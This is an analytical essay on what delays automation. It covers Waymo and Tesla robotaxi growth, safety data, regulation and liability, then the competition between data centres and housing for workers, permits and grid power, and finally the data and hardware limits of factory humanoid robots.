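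It took another 11 years to offer driverless rides to the public, mostly for technical reasons. A car that copes with ordinary traffic can still fail when a police officer waves it through a red light or a mattress falls off a truck, and engineers need many miles of driving to see enough such cases. According to Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles*, Waymo needed ten years for its first 10 million autonomous miles on public roads and only about one more for the next 10 million. The law was a small obstacle in Arizona, whose governor had invited companies to test there in 2015. Waymo opened its driverless service in the suburbs of Phoenix in October 2020.

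San Francisco took longer, partly for legal reasons. Waymo's cars were driving there without anyone at the wheel by spring 2022, but the state did not let the company charge for driverless rides throughout the city until August 2023. Waymo was still improving its software during those months, so the wait for a permit delayed the service by at most about a year and a half.

Other companies gave up because they lacked the money or patience to continue. Ford and Volkswagen shut down their joint venture Argo AI in 2022. In October 2023 a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, hit a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path, then dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with severe injuries. California suspended Cruise's permits, partly because it found that the company had withheld information about the crash. General Motors stopped funding the service in December 2024,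 after spending more than $10 billion on Cruise. It did so mainly for financial reasons, although the suspension was also a legal obstacle.

Alphabet kept funding Waymo, which grew from 10,000 rides a week in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025. eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good* extrapolated that trend to predict a million rides a week by early 2026.

| Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
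| Google co-founder Sergey Brin, 2012: ordinary people will be able to use driverless cars within five years | The first driverless service open to the public started after eight years, in a few suburbs |
| Chris Urmson, head of Google's project, 2015: his 11-year-old son should not need a driving licence at 16 | No driverless service was open to the public when his son reached that age |
| Tesla's chief executive Elon Musk, 2019: more than a million Tesla robotaxis in 2020 | Tesla had about 1,300 in December 2026 |
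| eWeek, 2025: a million Waymo rides a week by early 2026 | Probably about 650,000 in September 2026 |

The last figure is an estimate, because Waymo's national ride count for that month is not public. *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) cites a Bloomberg breakdown totaling at least 3,800 Waymo cars, at least 2,100 of them in California. If cars elsewhere are as busy as California's, the fleet gives about 2.8 million rides a month. Herger's own estimate of 4 million assumes 1.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area alone, which would leave almost none of California's official total for the 900 cars in Los Angeles.

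### California's record month

The California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services, publishes the most detailed figures. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that Waymo gave 1,528,823 driverless rides in the state in September 2026, a record and 50% more than a year earlier. The quarter as a whole was less impressive. The second-quarter figures below for rides, miles and collision rate are calculated from the changes Hubbard reports.

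| Waymo in California, 2026 | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Rides | About 4.2 million | 4.08 million |
| Miles driven | About 28 million | 33.3 million |
| Share of miles without a rider | 41.1% | 47.9% |
| Average trip with a rider | 3.93 miles | 4.25 miles |
| Remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Collisions per million miles | About 10 | 6.0 |

Waymo stopped using freeways in the spring and did not resume until the end of July, more than two months later. Without freeways, a trip across Los Angeles takes much longer, so some riders travel another way and each car completes fewer trips a day. Rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August, down from 315,000 in June, then rose to 357,000 in September as the cars regained access to freeways. September was only 8% above the previous peak in April. Growth of 50% a year would have produced an increase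 of about 18% over those five months, so the pause may have cut Waymo's normal growth roughly in half. The pause may not be the only cause, since the weakest months came partly after the freeways had begun to reopen.

Hubbard suggests several reasons for the empty miles, including a fleet that grew faster than demand and driving to prepare for new areas. In August the commission had given Waymo permission to serve Sacramento, San Diego and more of the areas around Los Angeles and San Francisco (Sinkewicz, 2026, *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*). Empty miles cost money because the cars use electricity, wear out and sometimes need help. Waymo's remote staff helped a stopped car 161,824 times in the quarter, or about once every 200 miles. The service no longer needs a driver in each car, but it still needs remote staff, whose workload has so far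 grown in line with the miles.

### Are the cars safer than human drivers?

The best comparison covers 271.3 million miles that Waymo drove without a human driver in five metropolitan areas up to June 2026. By that comparison, Waymo's cars had 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, 82% fewer with any injury, and 93% fewer that injured a pedestrian.

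Waymo's researchers count the crashes that the company must report to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration. They calculate the human crash rate by dividing police-reported crashes by the miles people drive in the same counties, giving more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human rate for injury crashes, because about 32% of these are never reported to the police. Waymo does the analysis itself, but other researchers can repeat it with public data, and the method appears in a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon, Chen and colleagues, 2025).

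The 95% reduction is based on three serious crashes, compared with about 58 expected. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere between about 85% and 99% through chance alone. US crashes kill about one person per 80 million miles driven, so 271 million miles is too few to measure the effect on deaths with confidence.

The human rate includes drunk drivers and people in old cars, so the result does not mean that Waymo is 95% safer than a sober driver in a new car. However, the age of the cars explains little of the gap. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of the latest vehicles, according to an insurance study summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026).

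The benchmark also leaves out freeways, and none of the cities in the data gets much snow. Quartz (2026) notes that the cars drive only on urban roads that have been mapped in advance. The evidence that Waymo reduces injuries is strong for warm cities and ordinary streets, but a regulator in Minnesota cannot use it to predict how the cars will behave in winter.

### How long until a tenth of American driving?

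Waymo drove 50.7 million miles in the second quarter of 2026 (Lambert, 2026, *Musk declares Tesla Robotaxi win over Waymo*), a rate of about 203 million miles a year. Americans drove 3,323.8 billion miles in 2025, according to the federal government's *Traffic Volume Trends*. Waymo would have to drive about 1,640 times as many miles to reach a tenth of that total.

If miles grow by a fraction *g* each year, a 1,640-fold increase takes ln(1,640)/ln(1 + *g*) years. That is 18.3 years at 50% growth, or late 2044, and 10.7 years if miles double every year, or early 2037.

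| Starting point | Growth of 50% a year | Doubling every year |
|---|---|---|
| All Waymo miles | 18.3 years | 10.7 years |
| Waymo plus Tesla's best week (558,000 miles) | 17.9 years | 10.5 years |
| Only Waymo miles with a rider, at California's share | 19.6 years | 11.4 years |

The growth rate matters much more than the starting point, and there is some evidence for both growth rates. In the year to the third quarter of 2026, Waymo's rides in California grew by 53% and its miles nearly doubled, although many of the added miles were empty. Growth was far faster between 2023 and 2025, when weekly rides increased 25-fold in two years. If growth keeps slowing, even 2044 is optimistic.

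At the current mileage per driverless car, covering a tenth of American driving would take roughly five million of them. At $50,000 each, they would cost $250 billion, not including depots and chargers. The car industry could make that many, since Americans buy around 16 million new vehicles a year, but robotaxi companies would also need to serve small towns and snowy regions where no robotaxi operates today.

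### Who has to give permission

Federal safety standards govern how a vehicle must be built, but cars, unlike drugs, do not need premarket approval. The manufacturer certifies that its vehicle meets the standards, and NHTSA investigates if it has doubts. The standards barely cover driving software. In a ruling quoted in Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026), NHTSA acknowledged that it has no performance requirements for such systems. Waymo's cars still have a steering wheel and pedals, so the company has been able to expand without a federal exemption.

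A manufacturer can ask for an exemption for vehicles without those controls, but each exemption covers at most 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*. A draft bill from January 2026 would raise the cap to 90,000. Zoox, an Amazon company, certified its own vehicle without a steering wheel in July 2022. According to Gear Live (2026), NHTSA opened an investigation in March 2023, and Zoox eventually asked for an exemption instead. In July 2026 it received one for commercial service, covering up to 5,000 vehicles over two years. The four-year wait was mostly for legal reasons, though nobody can be sure that Zoox's software was ready in 2022.

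Tesla put its Cybercab, which has no steering wheel or pedals, into service in Austin on 3 September 2026 without asking NHTSA for permission, and the agency opened an investigation the next day. NHTSA had already proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only software can drive. According to The Next Web's *Zoox asked NHTSA for permission and got it*, Tesla's position would improve considerably if that change took effect while the investigation was open. The Cybercab has since reached Dallas, and Tesla plans to start service in Miami on 10 December.

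States decide whether a car may drive on their roads without a person at the wheel and whether the company may charge for rides. Some require permits, some allow only tests, and some still require a human driver. Nevada allowed Tesla 10 robotaxis in Las Vegas after the company asked for 5,000, according to The Next Web.

Cities usually have less power than states. San Francisco's officials opposed the 2023 permits, but the decision was the state's, and Texas has barred its cities from regulating driverless cars since 2017. A city can still keep driverless cars off property it controls. Waymo could not start operating at San Francisco's airport until it reached an agreement with the airport in September 2025.

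### Bills in Congress and the states

Congress has tried to replace this patchwork since 2017. That year, the House passed the first SELF DRIVE Act unanimously, but a companion bill never reached the Senate floor. The Eno Center for Transportation's *Contextualizing Current Congressional Efforts on Autonomous Vehicles* attributes this to opposition from senators who feared the bill would override state safety laws, trial lawyers who objected to binding arbitration, and unions and safety groups. A second version in 2021 did not get out of committee.

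The SELF DRIVE Act of 2026 would require manufacturers to write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the vehicle is safe, and give it to the regulator on request, but they would not have to wait for approval. In return, states could no longer ban the sale or introduction of such vehicles. Sidley points out that states might still be able to regulate vehicles already in use, for instance by revoking an operating licence. A House panel advanced the bill on 10 February, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Panel Moves Bill to Let More Autonomous Vehicles Hit Roads* (2026), but by June the full committee still had no bipartisan agreement.

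A separate bill, the $580 billion BUILD America 250 Act for highways, covers driverless trucks. *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) explains that it would give the Department of Transportation two years to write a national standard requiring manufacturers to show that a driverless truck is at least as safe as one with a driver. A person would still have to ride in school buses and in trucks carrying hazardous loads. Despite the article's title, only a committee had passed the bill, by 62 votes to 2 in May. The committee's chairman then postponed the floor vote until after the August recess, *Graves* (Ogozalek, 2026) reports, and the bill had not become law by 30 September, the deadline for renewing the highway programmes. In November, Transportation for America's *TELL CONGRESS* (2026) called on Congress to drop the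 bill and start again. Neither bill had become law by mid-November, and both will expire if Congress does not pass them before its term ends in early January.

Unions have been more successful in the states. Groups tied to the Teamsters, who represent many truck drivers, and to the AFL-CIO labour federation helped to block bills in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland, according to Bloomberg Government's *Push for Driverless Car Legalization Stalls in States Nationwide* (2026). They cited job losses, road safety and local control. By May the bills had stalled and the legislatures in Virginia, Oregon and Maryland had finished their regular sessions, so supporters there will probably have to try again in 2027. Driverless trucks already operate in Texas, but *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes opposition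 and litigation as they spread.

In a state that requires a driver, driverless taxis stay out unless the state passes a new law, so the unions do not need to persuade anyone that the cars are dangerous. Better safety data may therefore change little there unless it also creates supporters who care about the issue as much as professional drivers do.

### Who pays after a crash

If a Waymo hits a cyclist, there is no driver to sue, so the cyclist has to claim against the company that runs the fleet. The cyclist can argue that the car drove worse than a careful person would have, or that its software was a defective product. The second argument needs expert witnesses and access to the company's data, which could cost far more than a court would award for a broken wrist. Some states have made it easier to identify who is responsible. Texas treats the owner of the driving system as the operator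 under its traffic laws, and since July 2026 police in California can send the manufacturer a notice when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule.

Responsibility is harder to settle when a person is supposed to supervise. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its backup driver was looking away from the road. Prosecutors charged the driver, not Uber. In 2025 a Miami jury considered a fatal crash in which the driver had been using Tesla's driver-assistance software. The jury assigned two thirds of the blame to the driver and one third to Tesla.

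A company that removes the human driver also loses someone who would have shared the blame for a crash. This gives the company a reason to wait until its software is reliable, and the resulting delay may have been useful. Liability has not stopped driverless cars, though it has stopped AI from reading medical scans on its own. Waymo controls its software, routes and maintenance, and insurers can estimate the cost of claims from its hundreds of millions of miles of driving. A company that sells diagnostic software to thousands of hospitals has neither advantage. Insurers will find it harder to price coverage when a fleet moves to a city with different weather or roads, because its past record will be a weaker guide there.

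### How much of the delay is American law?

Texas offers a rough test of whether regulation delays driverless taxis, because it has allowed cars to drive themselves without a person inside since 2017. Tesla did not start its robotaxi service in Austin until June 2025, with 10 to 12 cars and an employee in each. The Austin fleet apparently did not run without those employees until August 2026 (Bonk, 2026, *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*). Because state law had allowed a driverless service for eight years before Tesla's launch, most of the wait was technical.

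Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo also uses radar, laser sensors and detailed maps. Tesla's equipment is cheaper, which could let it expand faster once its software is good enough. *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026) reports that Tesla's unsupervised miles rose from 380,000 in late July to more than a million by early September. In one October week, its cars drove 438,000 miles in Austin, more than Waymo's weekly average there in the spring. But Lambert calculates that Waymo was driving about seven times as many miles nationally. Tesla's safety record is also too short to judge. If its cars had serious-injury crashes at the same rate as human drivers in Austin, even 10 million miles would produce about two.

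China has different laws and a government that has promoted the industry, but driverless taxis arrived there at about the same time as in the United States. Baidu began offering paid rides with no one at the wheel in Wuhan and Chongqing in August 2022, almost two years after Waymo's public launch near Phoenix. Baidu reported 250,000 driverless rides a week in October 2025, a level Waymo had reached that April. If American law had been the main obstacle, Chinese companies would probably be clearly ahead. The comparison is imperfect because Chinese companies also need permits city by city, and lower taxi fares there make it harder to earn back the cost of a car.

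American law therefore explains little of the delay before 2020. It probably delayed Waymo by months in San Francisco and Zoox by up to four years. It matters more now because the cars work well enough that a permit can be the only thing missing. Kothari notes that most of Tesla's robotaxis are in Texas and Florida, which have fewer restrictions than other states. If New York allowed driverless taxis, Waymo could probably launch there much faster than it did in Phoenix, but it would still need cars, depots and a winter of testing in the snow.

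## Building houses, data centres and power supply

In the third quarter of 2026, business investment in the United States grew at an annual rate of 12.7%, the fastest since 2020, while investment in housing fell at a rate of 3.3%. Much of the business growth came from AI, as companies built data centres, the buildings full of chips where they train and run AI models. Investment in computers and related equipment grew at a rate of 37.4%. Rainey (2026) writes in *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* that data centres squeezed out home building.

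One quarter's figures can't prove that, because mortgage rates also affect how many homes builders start. But the two kinds of building compete for electricians, and both need land, local permission and a connection to the grid. The main difference is that data centre developers can pay more to get past an obstacle. If a data centre costs $40 billion, including its chips, a $50,000 bonus for each of 1,000 electricians would add about 0.1% to the bill. A house builder who paid the same bonuses would lose most of their buyers.

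*Thoughts on the AI buildout* counts 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers in the United States, and predicts that big salary offers will ease the labour shortage at data centres for at least the next few years. But training an electrician takes years, so in the meantime many of the workers who accept will leave other building sites.

### Why builders became less productive

*The Strange and Awful Path of Productivity in the U.S. Construction Sector* (Goolsbee and Syverson, 2023) shows that productivity in American construction has been falling for decades. According to a University of Chicago summary, reposted on Slashdot under the same title, value added per construction worker was about 40% lower in 2020 than in 1970. Productivity in the whole economy doubled over roughly the same period.

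Some of the fall could be measurement error. If statisticians overestimate how much building prices have risen, they underestimate how much builders produce. Goolsbee and Syverson also measured housing productivity by physical output and found it was falling or at best stagnant, and that builders get less output from their materials than they used to. In most industries, efficient producers take business from inefficient ones, but states with more productive builders have not gained a larger share of construction and may even have lost some.

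The causes of stagnant construction productivity are disputed. *Why Has Construction Productivity Stagnated?* (D’Amico, Glaeser and colleagues, 2026) extends the record back to 1900. Homes built per construction worker hardly changed until 1940, rose sharply after the Second World War and fell sharply after 1970. The post-war boom shows that building can become more efficient. The paper attributes the later fall to local land-use rules. If a town limits each project to 20 homes, builders stay small, and a small firm has little reason to invest in machinery or a standard design. Glaeser told the Harvard Gazette (2025) that such rules make every project small and bespoke, which prevents mass production.

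The timing fits this explanation. ITIF (2025), a technology think tank, reports that construction productivity fell 40% between 1970 and 2000, when land-use rules were becoming stricter. But the rules may not explain the whole fall. Construction productivity has also grown slowly in other rich countries with different planning laws, and housing rules cannot directly explain slow progress in building roads.

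### From buying land to moving in

Suppose a builder wants to put 40 houses on a field at the edge of an American town. The times in the table are rough and vary a lot between places.

| Step | Rough time | What would shorten it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and buying land | Weeks to months | AI could search records and check ownership, but the owner has to agree to sell |
| Rezoning and planning approval | Months to years | A law allowing homes there without a council vote |
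| Design and engineering | Weeks to months | AI |
| Building permits | Weeks to more than a year | AI could check drawings, and a law could set deadlines |
| Roads, sewers and utility connections | Months | More crews and equipment, possibly robots later |
| Foundations, frame and roof | 2 to 3 months | Factory-made parts and robots |
| Wiring, plumbing and finishing | 4 to 5 months | Robots that can work in cramped, unfamiliar rooms |
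| Final inspection and permission to occupy | Days to weeks | A law allowing inspection by video, perhaps with AI |

An American single-family house took about nine months on average from permit to completion in 2024. Robots that doubled the speed of all the physical work would save about four months. In some cities, getting permission takes far longer than building. California officials reported in 2023 that housing projects in San Francisco waited an average of 523 days for planning approval and another 605 for building permits. AI could fill in the application in minutes, but neighbours could still object. Dourado's view that land-use politics holds back housing therefore fits San Francisco well. In a Texas suburb that issues permits in a few weeks, robots would save a larger share of the total time.

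### Katerra and the mobile home

Katerra, a Californian company founded in 2015, tried to move much of the physical work into factories. It planned to make walls, floors and other parts for apartment buildings and assemble them on site. It raised about $2 billion, much of it from the Japanese investor SoftBank, and filed for bankruptcy in June 2021.

Katerra failed mostly for commercial reasons. It bought contractors and architecture firms and opened factories before it had settled on a standard product. Its projects ran over budget, the pandemic disrupted its sites, and one of its main lenders collapsed. A factory owner also has to keep paying for machines when orders fall, whereas a traditional builder can stop hiring subcontractors. Regulation probably added to Katerra's problems, because factories save money by making the same part many times, and building codes and planning requirements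 differ between cities. But the company was losing money even on buildings it already had permission to build, so faster permits alone would not have solved its problems.

Manufactured homes, often called mobile homes, show the effect of the law more clearly. They leave the factory nearly complete, follow a single federal building code and cost about half as much per square foot as a house built on site, not counting land. Yet sales have fallen from more than 500,000 a year in the early 1970s to around 100,000. Many towns ban them or confine them to a few areas. Sales also suffer because buyers often pay more for their loans and some people dislike how the homes look. Still, the technology has worked for half a century. Better factory robots might have lowered Katerra's costs, but they would not remove towns' restrictions on manufactured homes.

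### How long a data centre takes

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to *AI data centers* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the sites through satellite images and permits. That count begins when workers visibly clear the land or start building, so it leaves out the time developers spend looking for a site, permission and power. The end date is partly an estimate, because Epoch AI assumes that a building will start operating 150 days after it has a roof, unless the cooling or power equipment is still missing.

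Power equipment can take longer to arrive than the building takes to construct. Large transformers, which lower the voltage from long-distance lines to a level a building can use, take an average of 128 weeks to arrive, according to a Wood Mackenzie survey cited in Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). The largest units take 144 weeks. NYU DRI's *Power Is the First AI Policy* puts the wait at four to five years, up from 24 to 30 months before the AI boom. The survey's average is about 29 months, which would mean that the average wait has hardly changed since before the boom. The longer figure may describe the worst cases, and the survey is better evidence of what most buyers face.

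| Step | Time | What a developer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Zoning and local permits | Months to more than a year | Choose another town, or offer to pay for roads and water |
| Construction | Under 2 years for the largest sites | Hire more workers and work around the clock |
| Grid connection | Often several years; up to 7 in Northern Virginia in 2024 | Generate power on site, or agree to use less when demand peaks |
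| Large transformers | About 2.5 years | Order before the project has a customer |
| Large gas turbines | About 3 to 7 years for orders placed in 2025 | Buy a place in the queue, or use smaller engines |

Some of these waits overlap, so the total can still be under three years. A developer that orders a transformer today and starts building in six months could have the transformer and the finished building at about the same time. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines roughly two years before it signed a contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft. A company has to be rich to order this early, since it may end up with turbines it doesn't need. House builders rarely order equipment years before they have permission to build.

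Shortages of skilled workers and equipment, along with local opposition, threaten some data centre projects even when big technology companies back them, according to Martucci (2026) in *The data center boom continues apace, but projects face mounting obstacles*. NYU DRI reports that nearly half of the 12 gigawatts of data centre capacity planned for 2026 faces delays or cancellation. (One gigawatt is about the output of a large nuclear reactor.) That figure probably overstates the loss, because developers announce more than they expect to build. As Mytton points out in *AI data center energy in 2026*, an announcement is a claim on power, land and political permission. Some companies make several claims for one project, then drop all but one.

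### Getting round the grid queue

A data centre that can't get enough electricity from the grid can generate its own. When Elon Musk's company xAI built its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis in 2024, it brought in gas turbines on trailers. Other developers use fuel cells or rows of engines, which are less efficient than a large power station but quicker to install. Data Center Frontier's *The Gigawatt Bottleneck* (2026) describes on-site generation as a growing response to power shortages, though it relies on a report by Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for this purpose.

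Developers are willing to pay much more for power they can get sooner. At $60 per megawatt-hour, a one-gigawatt data centre running at full load spends about $525 million a year on electricity. On-site power at twice the price would add another $525 million a year. But if the data centre holds $25 billion of chips that stay useful for five years, each year the installed chips wait for power wastes $5 billion, far more than the extra cost of electricity.

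A developer that generates its own power from gas avoids the grid queue, but it needs a pipeline, spare generators for breakdowns and usually an air pollution permit. Federal law gives the regulator up to a year after receiving a complete application to decide on a permit for a large new source of pollution. In Memphis, xAI ran its turbines for about a year before the county granted a permit for 15 of them in July 2025. The company argued that temporary turbines didn't need one. Residents who breathed the exhaust had less time to object before the turbines started than they would have had with an ordinary power station.

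A developer can also build next to an existing power station. In December 2025, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which regulates long-distance power lines, set conditions for such deals in PJM, the grid operator for 13 eastern and midwestern states and Washington, D.C. According to JD Supra's *FERC Directs PJM to Facilitate Faster Integration of Large Electric Loads*, the power station's owner must pay for any upgrades needed to keep the grid reliable, and the station can't withdraw its capacity from the grid until they are in service. Otherwise, a data centre could take over a nuclear plant's output and leave nearby homes short of power. In January 2026, FERC also approved rules for connecting very large users, and new power stations built to serve them, in the Southwest Power Pool's region, Climate Solutions Law reports.

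A data centre may also be able to connect before the utility has built a new power station if it agrees to run on batteries when demand peaks. Grids need enough capacity for these peaks, such as hot August afternoons, even though they last only a few hours a year. But batteries can cover only a few hours at a time, and they don't replace a missing transformer.

### What voters and regulators decided in 2026

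On 3 November 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centres, and in all but one they chose restrictions or bans or refused to support new sites (Trapnell, 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects. Ohio had 21 of the measures. Five of its communities, including Granville and Piqua, banned data centres outright, and four others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts, about as much as 20,000 homes. One Wisconsin community will require a vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. Opponents were angry about electricity bills and pollution (Mahoney, 2026, *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*).

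The measures cover a tiny share of American towns, and some were only advisory, so their direct effect on national construction is small. A developer turned away by Piqua can try somewhere else. But few places have cheap land, a high-capacity power line and willing neighbours, and opposition could spread. In an October poll, 71% of Ohioans favoured a temporary ban on new data centres. House builders have faced similar opposition for decades. A large data centre can bring a town far more tax revenue than a row of houses, which may win over some councils, but the November votes suggest many residents don't think the money is enough.

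The federal government is trying to speed up grid connections. In October 2025 the Energy Secretary directed FERC to consider new rules for large electricity users, according to Troutman Energy Report. On 18 June 2026, FERC separately ordered each regional grid operator to justify its existing rules or propose better ones. FERC (2026) suggested treating a new commercial or industrial site as a large load if its peak demand is at least 50 megawatts. The agency stopped short of what the Trump administration wanted, according to *Federal Regulators Tell Electric Grid Operators to Fix Their Rules* (Sorg and Paullin, 2026). The law firm Willkie (2026) compares the orders with earlier region-by-region proceedings that produced workable terms while limiting lawsuits. A single national rule could have been simpler for developers, but opponents could have delayed it in court.

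Even urgent reform has moved slowly since then. In October FERC rejected most of PJM's plan for large users (Howland 2026, *FERC rejects most of PJM’s large load interconnection plan*). PJM had wanted to cut power to large users that had not arranged matching new generation. FERC said the plan intruded on the states' powers and appeared discriminatory. On 16 November PJM proposed reviewing connection requests from large users and new power stations together within one year (Howland 2026, *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*). Even if FERC approves the faster review, any transformers and lines needed will still have to be built.

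AI may speed up the review of power stations' applications to connect to the grid. PJM began working with Google in 2025 on software to process these applications, and much of an engineer's work on them consists of models and documents. The benefit will be small wherever the wait for equipment is longer than the wait for review.

### How far power limits AI

AI models keep improving when regulators delay a new drug or a robotaxi service, but AI companies need data centres to train better models. If a town refuses permission to build one or an electrical transformer arrives a year late, the next model may be late too. Delays in this sector can therefore slow both AI progress and its impact on society, which narrows the gap between them.

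The computing power of the largest AI data centre has so far doubled every seven months, according to Epoch AI. It rose from the equivalent of about 80,000 H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, in August 2024 to about 760,000 by late May 2026. The electrical capacity of the largest site has doubled only every ten months, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. The difference comes mostly from better chips, which do about 40% more computing per unit of energy each year.

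These figures can be used to estimate roughly how a power shortage would affect computing power. If power grows by a factor of *p* each year and efficiency by a factor of 1.4, computing power grows by a factor of 1.4*p*. The table shows this calculation for the largest site.

| Growth in electrical capacity | Growth in computing power per year | Time for computing power to double | Computing power after two years |
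|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every 10 months, as now | 3.2 times | 7 months | 10 times today's |
| Doubles every 20 months | 2.1 times | 11 months | 4.5 times today's |
| Stops | 1.4 times | 25 months | 2 times today's |

So a severe power shortage would greatly slow the growth of AI computing without stopping it. The last row is optimistic, because the owner would have to replace all its old chips to get the full gain in efficiency. But capability doesn't depend only on the largest site, since companies can also improve their algorithms and spread a training run across several sites. Epoch AI has sketched a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen sites thousands of kilometres apart, though it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites first.

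People in the industry disagree about whether power is already the tightest limit. In late 2025 Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the company had chips it couldn't plug in because it lacked buildings with power. In December 2025 researchers at Epoch AI argued that power was less of a bottleneck than most people thought. Demand for AI chips still exceeded supply in November 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, which suggests that most buyers had somewhere to run them. China adds far more generating capacity each year than the United States, yet Huawei's data centre in Horinger has only about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China is short of advanced chips, and plentiful electricity has not made up for that.

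The evidence suggests that power now delays individual projects by months or years and raises their cost, but has not yet slowed the overall trend much. It could become a bigger constraint from 2028. To stay on trend, a one-gigawatt site today would have to be followed by a site of about five gigawatts in two years. In its June analysis, Epoch AI expected the largest known project, Meta's Hyperion, to reach the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s in January 2028. Even if Meta finishes on time, that would mean a doubling about every eight months since May 2026, slightly slower than the recent trend. Total demand is also rising. Anthropic estimated in 2025 that AI in the United States would need at least 50 gigawatts by 2028, compared with about 30 gigawatts of AI capacity worldwide at the end of 2025.

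Everyday use of AI is easier to power than the largest training runs. Epoch AI says a single chatbot query takes less energy than a microwave oven uses in ten seconds, so one gigawatt could power at least 8 billion queries a day. Companies can also spread queries across many smaller data centres, wherever there is spare power. AI agents that work for hours use far more energy, and their numbers are growing.

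If power runs short, an AI company has to choose between serving customers and training its next model. Putting customers first would slow capability growth and narrow the gap between what AI can do and its impact on society. If the company puts training first, its models will keep improving while hospitals and builders pay more to use them, and the gap will grow.

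## General-purpose robots in factories

A company rarely needs permission to put a robot on its assembly line. In the United States, robots need no premarket approval, and although workplace safety law applies, no agency has to inspect a robot before the company uses it. Factories are therefore a good place to see what would delay the automation of physical work if no regulator objected.

Factories have used robots since the 1960s, but most of these are arms bolted to the floor that repeat a programmed movement. A general-purpose robot would carry out a new instruction, such as to sort a box of brackets by size, without an engineer reprogramming it. Many companies give such robots a human shape because factories are already designed for human bodies.

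### From a camera image to a movement

The Chinese company UBTech launched a factory humanoid, the Walker S3, on 29 November 2026. *UBTech's Walker S3 Humanoid Works Eight-Hour Shifts and Swaps Batteries* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the robot runs a vision-language-action model, which turns instructions and camera images directly into movement.

Developers usually build such a model on one already trained on text and pictures from the web, so it can tell a bracket from a bolt. A person then steers a robot through a task by remote control, often hundreds of times, while a computer records the camera images and joint positions. The model learns from these recordings to predict the operator's next movement. At work, it takes in new images several times a second and outputs the next movement, which faster controllers turn into motor commands. If the bracket slips, the next image shows it and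 the model can correct the grip. But a small error can put the arm in a position that no recording covers, where the next prediction is likely to be worse.

Language models learned from text that people had written for other reasons, but almost nobody had recorded the joint positions of a robot arm, so robot companies have to produce that data themselves. A training centre that opened in May in Cixi, a manufacturing city in eastern China, has 40 robots and expects to collect more than 90 hours of effective training a day, according to People's Daily's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026). That is about 33,000 hours a year. Meta trained its 2024 language model Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens, or pieces of words, which would take a person about 750 million hours to read. The comparison is loose because an hour of video and movement contains more raw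 data than an hour of reading, but the gap is still very large.

Tesla collects driving data from its customers' cars, but it has no such fleet of Optimus, its humanoid robot. It therefore plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 of the robots and have them practise tasks, according to Lambert (2026), in *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem*. If 10,000 robots practised for ten hours a day, they would produce over a thousand times as much data as the centre in Cixi. Simulations and videos of people at work can supply more data, but they are poor at showing how hard to squeeze a soft object. Recordings from one robot may also be of limited use for another with different hands.

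### Getting through a shift

A robot that succeeds 97% of the time can look excellent in a video but still fail too often to be much use in a factory. If it handles one part every 18 seconds, it makes 1,600 attempts in an eight-hour shift and fails 48 times, or once every ten minutes. If a worker has to come over each time, the factory saves little. Dust and reflections can interfere with the cameras, and hours of continuous work heat the motors and wear out the joints. Elon Musk told investors in October that Tesla still had to make sure Optimus doesn't wear out after a month of use.

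Hands are the hardest part of a general-purpose robot to build. A finger has to be soft enough to handle delicate objects but tough enough to survive constant rubbing, and it can't heal as skin does. Tesla's engineers also have doubts about whether the custom gears in their robot's hand are reliable. Lou Lingtong, who runs the sewing-robot company Aitu, compares handling fabric to picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little lets it slip. People judge the force largely by touch, while many robots rely mostly on cameras.

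Denain and Rivière (2026) point out in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* that warehouses and light manufacturing don't need full dexterity, and that the company Physical Intelligence has done high-precision tasks with simple grippers. A two-fingered gripper could therefore be enough to move boxes years before any robot can thread a wiring harness through a car door.

Battery life looks like a smaller problem. UBTech says the Walker S3 can work an eight-hour shift on two batteries, which it swaps in 30 seconds. Each is rated for 3,000 charges, so at three charges a day it would last almost three years. These are the maker's figures for a newly launched robot, but if the batteries run down sooner, factories could have them swapped more often.

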